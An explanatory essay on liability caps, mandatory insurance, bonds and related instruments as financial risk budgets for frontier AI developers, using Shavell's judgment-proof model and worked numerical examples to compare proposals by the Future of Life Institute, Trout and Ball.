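# Liability caps, bonds and mandatory insurance as risk budgets for AI developers

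## What it means to give an AI developer a risk budget

A risk budget for an AI developer is a set amount of liability or insured loss that the developer must be able to bear in exchange for permission to deploy a model. Before release, the developer shows that this amount would be available if the model did harm. The money may come from an insurance policy, a bond, the developer's own assets or a claim on its competitors. The developer keeps a good deal of freedom over how it makes the model safe. The proposals mostly concern frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

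Drivers, contractors and nuclear operators already have to show that they can pay for the harm they might cause, as the law professor Weil notes in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026). Massachusetts made car owners carry liability insurance in 1927, and every other US state except New Hampshire eventually did the same, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS. The CSIS paper adds that nearly all major oil ports turn away tankers that lack insurance for spills and collisions. When American and European sanctions cut Iranian cargoes off from that insurance in 2012, Iran's oil exports plummeted without a blockade.

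As of early December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to require frontier developers to carry insurance or post a bond before they deploy a model. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, creates no new liability for harm (Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes licensing, testing and liability in the three main bills before the US Congress, but no duty to insure. The model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make frontier developers pay for catastrophes even if they had taken care, but its key provisions include no insurance or bond requirement.

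### The vocabulary of a car policy

Suppose a driver runs into a shopfront. *Liability* is the driver's legal duty to pay for the damage. An insurer agrees to pay this for the driver in return for a yearly price, the *premium*. To set the premium, the insurer starts from the *expected loss*, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. If a driver has a one-in-fifty chance each year of a crash that costs other people $20,000, the expected loss is $400 a year. The premium has to be higher, say $600, because the insurer has to pay staff and keep reserves for bad years.

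The driver pays the first part of any claim, perhaps $1,000, which is called the *deductible*. The insurer pays the rest, up to a *policy limit* of perhaps $100,000. If the crash does $150,000 of damage, the driver also owes the roughly $50,000 above the limit. If the driver doesn't have that money, the shopkeeper isn't compensated for that part of the damage.

A driver who no longer pays for crashes has less reason to avoid them. Economists call this *moral hazard*. Insurers can reduce it by requiring a deductible, charging careless customers more, monitoring customers, and refusing claims from those who break the policy's terms. The central question of *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) is whether these efforts outweigh the moral hazard that insurance itself creates. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a specialist AI insurer with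 a business interest in the answer, though according to the paper, AIUC did not fund the research. Much of the case for AI insurance comes from sources with similar connections. AIUC also led the longest recent blueprint for the market, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), which lists Weil among its many contributors.

Insurers buy their own insurance, called *reinsurance*, so that one huge event or a run of related claims does not ruin them. A large company can also set up a *pure captive*, an insurance company that it owns and that covers nobody else. A haulage firm with a captive can meet a legal duty to insure its lorries, but the money stays within the group and no outsider checks the brakes. Trout expects the largest AI companies to meet insurance requirements this way if the law lets them.

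### From the driver to the developer

Weil's proposal for frontier AI divides the work as car insurance does. The government sets the minimum cover and checks that insurers are solvent, and it can do both without judging which models are safe. Insurers assess the risk using what they can observe before any loss, such as the computing power used in training, the results of safety evaluations and the scope of deployment. They then set the premium, and they can write safety rules into the contract.

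The budget belongs to the company, not to a particular model. Policies last a year and cover ordinary updates. The developer would need a fresh assessment from the insurer for a new frontier training run, or to publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) of a model it had offered only through its own servers. A developer that cannot afford the premium has to slow down or change direction, which Weil regards as the system working as intended.

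The budget analogy is hardest to apply to the sums involved, because private money can back a budget for only the lower layers of possible harm, nowhere near the whole of it. Trout thinks a mandate with policy limits of around $100 million would achieve little, and contrasts it with one that demands $2 billion or more. According to CSIS, OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million of cover at present. Trout estimates that commercial insurers will provide at most $20 billion to any single company across all its policies. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and thinks an AI-enabled catastrophe could cost as much or more.

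The insurance that developers already hold does not give them a risk budget for catastrophes either. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. The policies also cap the payout for any one claim far below the total stated on the front of the policy.

### An amount of money, or a permitted probability

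"Risk budget" is not a settled term. Writers on AI liability speak instead of minimum coverage, policy limits, caps or financial responsibility. Where the phrase does occur, it often means something else, namely the amount of risk that a system may carry. *CENTRY* (2026), a technical framework for monitoring AI risk, gives a maximum allowable risk to each of three components (datasets, hardware and models) and adds them up:

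$$B = B^{(D)} + B^{(H)} + B^{(M)}$$

A system is acceptable as long as its estimated risk *R* stays at or below the budget *B*. The operator tracks how much of the budget each component uses, and no money changes hands. An older LessWrong discussion, *Risk Contracts a Crackpot Idea to Save the World*, proposed an extreme version of this idea. Under it, nobody could build an intelligent system without a risk budget, and each person alive in 2016 would start with a permitted 10⁻¹⁵ probability of catastrophe, or roughly seven in a million for the whole world population that year.

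The two meanings of "risk budget" have different consequences for a developer with a more dangerous model. For an accident that would do $1 billion of damage, a rule about probability might allow a developer to run a one-in-10,000 chance per year, while a rule about money would require it to show that it could pay the $1 billion. A second developer whose model was ten times as dangerous, with a one-in-1,000 chance per year, would break the probability rule and could not deploy. It could still satisfy the money rule if it found an insurer. Its expected loss would be $1 million a year, compared with $100,000 for the first developer, so it would pay a higher premium, at least if the insurer could tell the two models apart.

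Someone has to estimate the probability under either rule, and hardly anyone now gives a figure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that no developer states its risk tolerance as severity times probability. OpenAI, for instance, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it doesn't make clear what probability of such harm it would accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists how to define acceptable risk for frontier AI in a way that connects to actual harm. With a budget in money, someone still has to guess the probability, but the guess moves from a regulator or the developer to an insurer, who loses money if the guess is bad. Below, "risk budget" always means the amount of money.

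### Compensation, price and inspection

The simplest use of a risk budget is to compensate victims. A company is *judgment-proof* when it cannot pay the full damages that a court could order, and setting money aside or buying insurance in advance raises the sum that victims can collect. A scheme can do only this. Trout's example is the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which draws mainly on a fixed tax per barrel, so a careful oil company pays the same rate as a careless one. Trout expects funds of this type to produce the worst moral hazard of any form of insurance.

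A budget can also put a price on risk. A developer that expects to be bankrupt after a catastrophe has little financial reason to prevent the part of the loss it would never pay. A premium makes the developer pay for some of that possible loss now, and if the insurer can see the developer's precautions and charges less for them, the savings begin to offset the cost of safety work. The Institute for Law & AI (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, makes a similar case for liability in general, arguing that it grows with the risk and leaves the choice of precautions to the companies, which often know best which ones are cheap and effective.

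Mandatory insurance can also bring in an outside inspector that loses money if it misjudges a developer's risk. Several current proposals would instead have developers hire licensed private auditors. Weil objects that an auditor whom the developer selects and pays has a reason to be lenient, much as credit-rating agencies had before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer that approves a dangerous developer has to pay for the mistake. Defenders of private auditors often cite Underwriters Laboratories, the product-testing body, but Weil points out that fire insurers backed its founding in 1894 because they stood to lose money if they misjudged a new hazard, electricity. Weil thinks the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety is a better model. Motor insurers fund its car ratings because they also pay the claims.

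Sceptics doubt that insurers will inspect much at all. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, the insurance scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff (2025) draw a comparison with cyber insurance and argue that liability for whatever harm AI systems cause may not be the most effective route to safety. CSIS is friendlier to insurance, but it reports that although cyber insurers' questionnaires became the working checklist for corporate IT security, the market took some twenty years to mature and never developed a way to verify the answers. Trout reports that sceptics also accuse insurers of underpricing risks to win customers and of coaching policyholders to avoid liability by box-ticking or hiding information. Another objection, which CSIS calls legitimate, is political: insurers are not accountable to voters and have no duty to weigh public interests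 beyond their own losses.

Weil concedes that in an extreme and very unlikely catastrophe, the insurer could not pay the full damages either, so it has no more at stake than a paid auditor. The argument for using insurers as inspectors therefore holds for harms they could be made to pay for. It extends to larger harms only to the extent that the same precautions prevent both. Weil believes they largely do, because better containment during testing and tighter security against model theft reduce both small and large losses.

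The discussion below focuses mostly on pricing and inspection, because they work before anyone is hurt and because the worst harms can hardly be compensated. As Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out, an AI system that killed a million people would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy.

### The instruments

Insurance is one of several ways to enforce a risk budget. A regulator could require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets, which Trout mentions as the standard alternative in the economics of judgment-proof firms. It could also make a catastrophe bond a condition of a licence. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes a version in which investors put money into a separate legal entity, which keeps it in safe assets while the developer pays the investors a regular return. If a disaster defined in the bond occurs, the investors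 lose their money.

Other proposals address harm that a single developer could not pay for. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes shared residual liability, under which all other frontier developers jointly pay the damages that the responsible one cannot. Each contributes according to its riskiness, which a formula might approximate from computing power and AI revenue. Trout has suggested that the government could charge risk-based premiums for disasters no private insurer will cover, in effect taxing the danger. Tradable permits would work like a carbon market, fixing the total risk and letting developers trade shares of it. So far, this idea has little support beyond an unsigned web page, the Delegation Risk Framework's *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation*.

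| Instrument | Who holds the money | Who sets the price | Who pays above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability with a legal cap | The developer, among its general assets | Nobody in advance; courts award damages after the harm | Victims, or the state if it has promised to |
| Minimum assets | The developer, which must keep them available | Nobody; the regulator sets only the amount | The developer until bankruptcy, then victims |
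| Mandatory insurance | An outside insurer and its reinsurers | The insurer, through the premium | The developer until bankruptcy, then victims |
| Catastrophe bond | A separate legal entity, on behalf of investors | Investors, through the return they demand | The developer until bankruptcy, then victims |
| Shared residual liability | The other frontier developers | A formula for each company's riskiness | Victims or the state, once the industry's money runs out |
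| Government charge | The state | The state | The state, if it acts as insurer of last resort |
| Tradable permits | Nobody; a permit has no fund behind it | Buyers and sellers, under a total that the state fixes | The developer until bankruptcy, then victims |

Lawmakers can combine these instruments in layers. In the US nuclear system, private insurance pays first, then a pool funded by reactor operators, then the government. Layering raises the limit on how much loss is covered, but victims or taxpayers still bear any loss above that limit, and a developer that knows this has less reason to prevent such losses.

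## How caps and limited assets change what a developer spends on safety

The less a developer can lose in a disaster, the less it gains by spending money to prevent one. The standard model of this comes from Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), a paper in law and economics about accidents in general. A company chooses how much to spend on safety each year. More spending makes a disaster less likely, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. If the company must pay for whatever harm it causes, it picks the spending *x* that makes its total expected cost as small as possible:

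$$x + p(x)\cdot K$$

Here *p(x)* is the yearly probability of a disaster. *K*, the most the company can lose in one, is the smallest of the harm, the company's assets and any legal cap on its liability. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who faces a possible judgment of $100,000 will take exactly as much care as if the judgment were $30,000.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a frontier developer's model could cause a disaster that does $100 billion of harm. If the developer spends nothing on safety, the probability is 1% a year. Every $35 million or so of yearly spending halves it, according to the formula below, with *x* in millions of dollars:

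$$p(x) = 0.01\,e^{-x/50}$$

The developer keeps spending until another dollar on safety saves only a dollar of expected loss. With *K* also in millions, this happens at

$$x = 50\,\ln\frac{K}{5{,}000}$$

as long as *K* is above $5 billion. Below that, the best choice for the developer is to spend nothing.

| Most the developer can lose | Safety spending per year | Yearly risk of disaster | Expected harm per year |
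|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion (the full harm) | $150 million | 0.05% | $50 million |
| $20 billion (its assets) | $69 million | 0.25% | $250 million |
| $5 billion (a legal cap) | $0 | 1% | $1 billion |
| $2 billion (a legal cap) | $0 | 1% | $1 billion |

A developer with $20 billion of assets spends $81 million a year less on safety than one that could pay for all the harm it might cause, and expected harm is $200 million higher.

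Spending drops to zero because even the first dollars, which reduce risk the most, save the developer less than they cost. The first $1 million lowers the yearly risk from 1% to about 0.98%. That reduction is worth $1 million to a developer that could lose $5 billion, but only $400,000 to one with a $2 billion cap. In this example, a developer therefore spends nothing on safety whether its cap is $4 billion or $40 million.

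The exact cut-off depends on the curve relating safety spending to risk. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, assumes that the very first precautions are extremely effective, so even a poor company takes some care, though too little. That seems realistic for the cheapest measures, which a developer would probably take under any cap. Limited assets also slightly encourage safety spending, an effect Shavell credits to the economist Randolph Beard, because victims can't collect money that the developer has already spent. With a 1% chance of disaster, each dollar spent on safety effectively costs the developer about 99 cents.

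Limited liability also affects whether the developer deploys the model at all. With a $2 billion cap, deployment adds only $20 million a year to the developer's expected costs, so it will release a model that earns $30 million a year even though the expected harm is $1 billion.

Some precautions, such as a fast way to shut a model down, mostly make a disaster smaller. A judgment-proof developer has even less reason to pay for these. A developer with $20 billion gains nothing by shrinking a disaster from $100 billion to $50 billion, because it loses everything either way. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, rework Shavell's 2005 model for this kind of precaution and find that banning judgment-proof parties from the activity can be best.

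So far the example has assumed strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, and Shavell shows that this can give a company with limited assets a stronger incentive to spend on safety. Suppose courts set reasonable care at $150 million a year. A developer with $40 billion in assets would spend the full $150 million to avoid liability, compared with $104 million under strict liability. A developer with $20 billion would choose to be negligent, because spending $69 million on safety and facing $50 million in expected damages costs it $119 million a year, which is less than $150 million. Negligence therefore raises safety spending only among developers that are fairly rich, and only if courts know what reasonable care is.

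### What insurance adds

Now suppose the law caps liability at $20 billion, and a developer with $20 billion of assets insures all of it. If the insurer can't observe safety spending, it has to charge a flat premium. A disaster then costs the developer nothing, so it spends nothing on safety and the risk goes back up to 1%. The insurer expects this, so it has to charge at least $200 million a year.

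If the insurer can observe safety spending, it can set the premium equal to the expected loss at whatever level of care the developer chooses. Each dollar spent on precaution then lowers the premium by as much as it would have lowered the developer's own expected loss, so the developer again spends $69 million. With a $50 million premium, its total cost is $119 million. It would pay $200 million to an insurer that could not observe its safety spending, so it gains by letting a competent insurer observe it.

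A small policy at a flat premium reduces a developer's safety spending only slightly. If the policy covers $2 billion, the developer still has $18 billion of its own to lose, and its spending falls from $69 million to $64 million.

These results depend on the cap. Without one, the victims of a $100 billion disaster would take the insurance money and then pursue the developer for the rest, so the developer would lose its own $20 billion with or without a policy. Shavell points out that in such cases flat-rate insurance weakens the incentive to take care only because the premium leaves the company with slightly less to lose. In the example, spending stays at $69 million. If the premium depended on care, the developer would take into account both the policy's $20 billion and its own $20 billion, and would spend $104 million. A liability cap combined with full cover at a flat premium is much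 worse for safety than either alone.

Mandatory cover makes the biggest difference to a developer with few assets. Without it, a developer with $1 billion spends nothing on safety. If it has to insure the full $20 billion at a premium that depends on its care, it spends $69 million, as much as a developer with $20 billion in assets. It would never buy this policy voluntarily, because its expected cost would rise from $10 million a year to $119 million, and 95% of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on victims. Shavell proves that a company that cares only about its average result never buys cover for losses it could avoid paying through bankruptcy. A more cautious company buys it only if it has enough assets at risk.

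Even a flat premium can improve a developer's decision about whether to deploy. The small developer would still take no care, but it would have to pay $200 million a year to deploy, so it would release only a model worth at least that much. Shavell's 1986 example is an electric utility with $200 million of assets that must buy a $1 billion policy before it runs a nuclear plant. The premium makes the utility think harder about whether to build the plant. After building it, the utility may skip extra inspections and staff training if neither affects the premium.

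The alternative is to require the developer to own $20 billion. This also produces $69 million of safety spending, and only the developer's balance sheet has to be checked. Shavell finds that a minimum-assets rule can beat compulsory insurance when insurers can't see how careful their customers are, and that insurance is better when they can. But an assets rule shuts out every developer that could afford $50 million a year in expected losses but doesn't have $20 billion. Compulsory insurance is less likely to shut out companies than individuals, because a company can borrow against its future profits to pay the premium. High premiums should therefore mainly deter companies whose products are not worth the risk.

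The case for using insurance as a risk budget therefore depends on whether insurers can tell a careful AI developer from a careless one.

### Whether more liability always buys more safety

In the worked example, safety spending keeps rising with liability. If *K* doubles from $200 billion to $400 billion, the developer spends another $35 million and the risk halves again. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, doubts that real developers would behave this way and argues that, for extreme risks, safety spending probably stops rising at some point. A cap far above about $200 billion would then produce no more care than one at that level, and developers would reduce their activity instead.

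This amounts to claiming that developers eventually run out of safety measures that work. If that happened at $184 million a year, the spending the formula gives for $200 billion, a cap at $200 billion would not reduce safety and would make the remaining liability easier to insure. Trout adds that bankruptcy already limits what any company pays, so a developer with mandatory insurance and a cap set well above its assets would still have more at stake than it does now.

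Trout offers no data for this, and gives $200 billion only as an example. Research can also add to the list of useful precautions, and a developer with more to lose has more reason to fund it. Reduced activity isn't necessarily bad either. In Shavell's model, a developer that faces the full expected harm and decides not to deploy has made the right decision, unless the AI model would have brought large benefits to people who don't pay for it. Trout thinks frontier AI may have such benefits, and cites them as another reason to keep premiums affordable.

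Greater liability may well stop making a developer more careful once it has tried every safety measure that works. Even if that is true at $200 billion, it doesn't support a low cap, because a developer whose liability is capped at $2 billion may not have started on those measures.

### Reasons to underspend that have little to do with assets

By 2025, Trout had come to doubt that limited assets were the main problem in frontier AI. Trout thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times in case of a major accident. The standard model includes only the potential loss of money a company already has, and Trout lists several other forces that it leaves out.

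The race for market share can also reduce safety spending. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every developer might prefer a slower and safer pace but none can trust its rivals to slow down too. Friedman's example is Musk, who has said that he held back on AI and humanoid robots for years, then decided they were coming anyway and that he would rather take part than watch. In the model, a race makes safety more expensive. Suppose each dollar spent on safety also costs the developer two dollars in business lost to rivals. With $20 billion at stake, its safety spending falls from $69 million to $14 million, and the risk triples to 0.75%.

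Competition rewards some kinds of safety work. Customers dislike chatbots that make things up, so a developer that fixes this gains sales. Trout expects developers to neglect precautions against rare disasters, because those precautions win no customers, and cites reports that leading companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release. Trout also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to get more priority. The reports and the survey suggest that developers spend too little on safety, but they don't measure the shortfall.

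A fair premium would make a developer face the expected loss, but it would not end the race, because spending on safety would still set the developer back just as much against its rivals. Trout accepts this and argues that insurers would also have to write safety rules into their contracts, pay for research themselves or refuse cover. An insurer doesn't care which of its customers wins the race, so it could at least hold all of them to a minimum standard.

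Insurance is better suited to correcting overconfidence. Trout suggests that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, since they move fastest. If the same developer with $20 billion believes that the risk without precautions is 0.2% a year when it is really 1%, it spends nothing on safety. Making it hold more assets helps only slowly, because it thinks it is very unlikely to lose them. A premium based on the insurer's estimate would bring spending back to $69 million, even if the developer thought the insurer was wrong. This works only if the insurer judges the risk better than the developer does. Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to learn from, so Trout can point only to their general experience of rare disasters and their habit of charging more when they are unsure.

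Another problem is that rivals can copy safety research. A developer that invents a better way to detect dangerous behaviour in a model bears the whole cost, while competitors get much of the benefit. Friedman notes that such tools are hard to profit from because others can easily copy or reverse-engineer them once they are released. Public anger after one company's disaster would also hurt every other developer, so each can free-ride on the caution of the rest. To address both problems, Trout proposes a single insurer for the whole industry, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders). It would benefit from safer practice at every developer, so it would have a reason to pay for shared research.

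Developers may also expect a bailout, because the US government increasingly regards frontier AI as vital to the economy and national security. A developer that counts on a bailout expects to lose less than its full assets in a disaster. Trout is unsure how strong this effect is. A quick look at the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill found little lasting public goodwill towards the companies responsible, and a government under pressure to punish the industry after a disaster is less likely to rescue it.

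The threat of bankruptcy can raise or lower a developer's spending on safety. Trout draws on work by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who point out that the owners of a bankrupt company lose its future profits as well as its present assets. If the main threat to the company is a ruinous lawsuit, it may take more care than is efficient. If the main threat is running out of money, safety spending makes that more likely, so the company takes even less care than the judgment-proof model predicts. Trout puts many AI start-ups in this second position.

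Trout doesn't measure any of these forces, so their ranking is a matter of judgment. Trout also works for an insurer, and the list consists of problems that an insurer might help correct. Still, the list weakens the case for relying on liability alone. Raising a cap from $2 billion to $20 billion gives a developer more to lose, but it does nothing about copied research or a mistaken belief that the model is safe.

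### Whether frontier developers could pay

Trout tested developers' ability to pay against a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon passed easily because each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In 2025, Anthropic was valued at about $60 billion but had annualised revenue of only about $2 billion and no profits. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion but had reportedly lost $5 billion in 2024 and expected to lose as much as $14 billion in 2026. Trout thought that either start-up might survive by raising more money, provided that the disaster didn't deter investors. xAI looked safer because Musk, who had a fortune of around $374 billion, backed it. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere, with revenue of $100 million or less, had no obvious way to pay.

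The figures for Anthropic are now out of date. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026), which reconstructs the company's finances from public records, puts its reported revenue at $4.8 billion for the first quarter of 2026, with a first operating profit reportedly projected for the second. Even at that rate, a $20 billion judgment would take slightly more than a year's revenue.

Anthropic's high market value is much less useful to victims than cash. It is the price investors put on profits the company has yet to make, and Anthropic can turn it into cash only by selling more shares or borrowing against its prospects. PitchBook (2026) calculated that, as of the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had used $126.8 billion of capital without generating any free cash flow overall. Other parties have claims on its money. Smalera lists a commitment of more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud business, a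 computing contract reported at $1.25 billion a month and a chip lease of around $36 billion that does not appear on the balance sheet. In a bankruptcy, secured lenders collect before victims do, and the owner of leased chips can take them back.

A disaster would also shrink the company's market value just when it needed to raise money. Customers might leave, regulators might halt deployment, and investors would have to guess at the damages. A company that had to raise $20 billion in the weeks after a catastrophe would have to accept whatever price investors offered.

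Market value does affect incentives, however, even if victims can never collect it. Suppose the developer in the worked example has a $2 billion cap, but a disaster would also cost it $50 billion in lost future business. With $52 billion at stake, it spends $117 million on safety, whereas with the cap alone it would spend nothing. A low cap may therefore weaken safety less for a very valuable developer than the simple model predicts. This protection is unreliable because it depends on investors and customers learning who caused the harm and punishing that company. The developer's loss of business also has no fixed relation to the harm done to outsiders.

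Shavell notes that companies can sometimes shield assets from liability, for example by putting a dangerous activity into a subsidiary that owns little. Even if the parent company is rich, victims would then have to persuade a court to hold it liable, unless the law made it liable from the start.

Whether a developer is judgment-proof depends on the size of the disaster. The largest technology groups could absorb $20 billion, while Anthropic might have to raise new money to do so. Friedman's lower benchmark for an AI catastrophe is Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage. A few of the big groups have assets worth that much on paper, though they couldn't sell all of them quickly. Friedman's higher benchmark is the estimated $16 trillion cost of COVID-19, far more than any single AI company could pay.

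## Which harms the law charges to the developer

A developer's ability to pay $20 billion matters only if a court can order it to pay. Suppose a legislature made every frontier developer buy $20 billion of liability insurance but also barred victims from suing. A liability policy pays what its holder legally owes, so the insurer would owe nothing after a disaster. The insurer would have no reason to inspect the developers' safety work and would charge a premium close to zero.

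In 2025, Weil and Mackenzie Arnold commented on a California working group's draft report, which favoured insurance but barely discussed liability. In the comments, published by the Institute for Law & AI, they argue that a company that doesn't expect to pay for harm has no reason to insure against it. They add that requiring insurance wouldn't solve the problem, because the policies would no longer reflect the risk. They warn that companies can escape liability through gaps in existing law, weak enforcement, federal laws that override state ones, or safe harbours, which protect companies from some lawsuits if they meet a stated standard.

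A bond that pays court awards has the same weakness. A catastrophe bond can pay out without a lawsuit, but lawmakers would still have to choose which harms to charge to the developer, by deciding which disasters trigger a payout and making the developer fund the bond.

### Preventing harm or winning lawsuits

The liability rule also affects what an insurer gains from making a developer safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has a $1 billion policy and a 1% chance each year of a disaster at least that large, and that a court would find it careless in 40% of such disasters. Under negligence, the insurer expects to pay $4 million a year. It can halve this by halving the risk of disaster or by halving the developer's chance of losing in court, for example by making it keep better records of its safety tests. If the records are cheaper, the insurer will start with them. Under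 strict liability, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. Halving the risk then saves it $5 million, while better records save it nothing.

The contrast between negligence and strict liability is less sharp in practice, because a jury is more likely to excuse a developer that really did test its model. Even under strict liability, a developer can deny that its model caused the harm. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan gives the example of a cyberattack that uses a model whose weights are public. The victims will struggle to prove which model the attacker used, whereas a developer that runs a model on its own servers can log its use. A developer that worries only about lawsuits therefore has a reason to release the weights, which is the riskier choice. Negligence law weakens this incentive a little, because a jury can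 hold that choice against the developer.

Ramakrishnan worries more broadly that any liability discourages companies from looking for risks. A bad test result can help victims prove causation, and it shows that the company knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. Insurers also want to avoid losing lawsuits, but they need test results to set premiums, so they have a reason to demand tests that a developer might prefer to skip.

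Under exclusive liability, victims can sue only the developer, not the cloud provider or the company that deployed the model. When several companies could be liable, each one's insurer gains by blaming the others. If only the developer can be liable, its insurer has to prevent disasters or dispute what caused them to avoid paying claims. Trout expects exclusive liability to reduce litigation and insurers' total exposure, which would lower premiums and make more cover available to developers.

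### Three proposals side by side

The Future of Life Institute's model bill for state legislatures, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), relies on strict liability alone. Trout would combine it with a liability cap and compulsory insurance. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball proposes protecting developers from many lawsuits if a licensed private body certifies them.

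| | Future of Life Institute | Trout | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, over $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure | "Critical AI occurrences", which cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses | Injury and loss of property when customers misuse a model |
| Does the developer's care matter? | No | No | A certified developer loses protection only for reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct |
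| Whom else can victims sue? | Other frontier developers that helped build the model; deployers and users only under other laws | Nobody | The customer who misused the model |
| Cap on damages | None | Yes, perhaps around $200 billion | None, but certified developers owe nothing for protected harm |
| Compulsory insurance | No | Yes | No |

### Strict liability without a limit

The institute's bill covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would classify their work as abnormally dangerous, the legal category that the Future of Life Institute associates with blasting and storing explosives. Victims would have to prove that a model caused the catastrophe, but not that the developer was careless. The developer could not defend itself by showing that the model acted on its own or contrary to its design.

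Liability under the Future of Life Institute's bill is joint, so victims could collect the whole sum from any frontier developer that contributed to the model. If one developer fine-tuned another's base model, for example, victims could sue the richer of the two and leave the developers to divide the damages between themselves. A parent company would also be liable if it managed the day-to-day AI work, which would partly close the subsidiary loophole that Shavell described. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

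The bill does not cap damages, but it limits the civil penalties a state could collect to $5 million per violation, unless the harm was a disruption of critical infrastructure. It does not require developers to hold insurance, a bond or minimum assets, so they would still be unable to pay in full for the largest disasters.

One clause might stop developers from buying insurance against liability under the bill. It voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a frontier developer for that liability. The institute wants to prevent developers from pushing costs onto small customers, but an insurance policy is also a promise to indemnify, so the clause, read literally, would void it too. An exception for licensed insurers would fix this.

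Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability because it makes developers pay for all the harm a model does, while much of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a medical chatbot suggests a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong, and the patient dies. A developer that had to pay in every such case might make the chatbot refuse many questions it would usually answer well. Weil replies that the government could subsidise beneficial uses instead. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't change what a developer lets the model say in a particular case, and that a subsidy precise enough to do so would be very hard to run.

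The institute's thresholds may not fully meet this objection. One wrong diagnosis doesn't kill 100 people, but the bill adds up deaths over any twelve months and across all of a developer's models. A developer with hundreds of millions of users could therefore reach 100 deaths through scattered mistakes. Applying the thresholds to each event separately would limit the bill to disasters, and victims of scattered mistakes could still sue for negligence.

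Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence works better than strict liability when a disaster would bankrupt the developer, as Shavell's model also predicts. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm and can choose among three levels of precaution. The last column adds safety spending to the expected loss of the developer's own $5 billion under strict liability.

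| Precautions | Cost | Risk of disaster | Total cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million |

Under strict liability, the developer takes only the basic precautions. Negligence works better if courts treat the advanced precautions as reasonable care, because the developer can then spend $50 million on them and owe nothing. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would also encourage the comprehensive precautions, but with these numbers it seems unlikely to. If courts required them, the developer would save $140 million by taking only basic care and risking bankruptcy. Yet the comprehensive precautions are by far the best for society, since they reduce expected harm from $2 billion to $200 million.

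Requiring insurance changes the result under strict liability. If the developer had to carry $20 billion of cover, at a premium equal to the expected loss, its total cost would be $260 million with basic precautions, $175 million with advanced ones and $225 million with comprehensive ones. It would choose the advanced precautions, and no court would have to decide what counts as reasonable care. So the lack of an insurance requirement is a bigger flaw in the institute's bill than its strictness.

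According to Ramakrishnan, Weil argues for strict liability because nobody can yet predict or prevent some dangerous behaviour in AI models, so a court applying negligence might find no precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be negligent. Pennsylvania's highest court took this view of medicines in 2014, when it ruled that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan has also found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by calling a model's dangerous behaviour unpredictable. Developers have instead argued that they took reasonable precautions.

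### Strict liability up to a limit

Trout's plan includes the insurance that the institute's bill lacks. A developer could not avoid paying by showing that it had been careful, but it could still argue that the person suing had wrongfully caused the event or failed to limit their own losses.

Trout leaves the definition of a critical AI occurrence open. It could depend on the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the use of a biological or other weapon, or damage to critical infrastructure. A legislature would have to settle this before insurers could write policies, because victims of a critical occurrence could sue only one company, for a capped amount, while victims of lesser incidents could sue several companies under ordinary law for unlimited damages.

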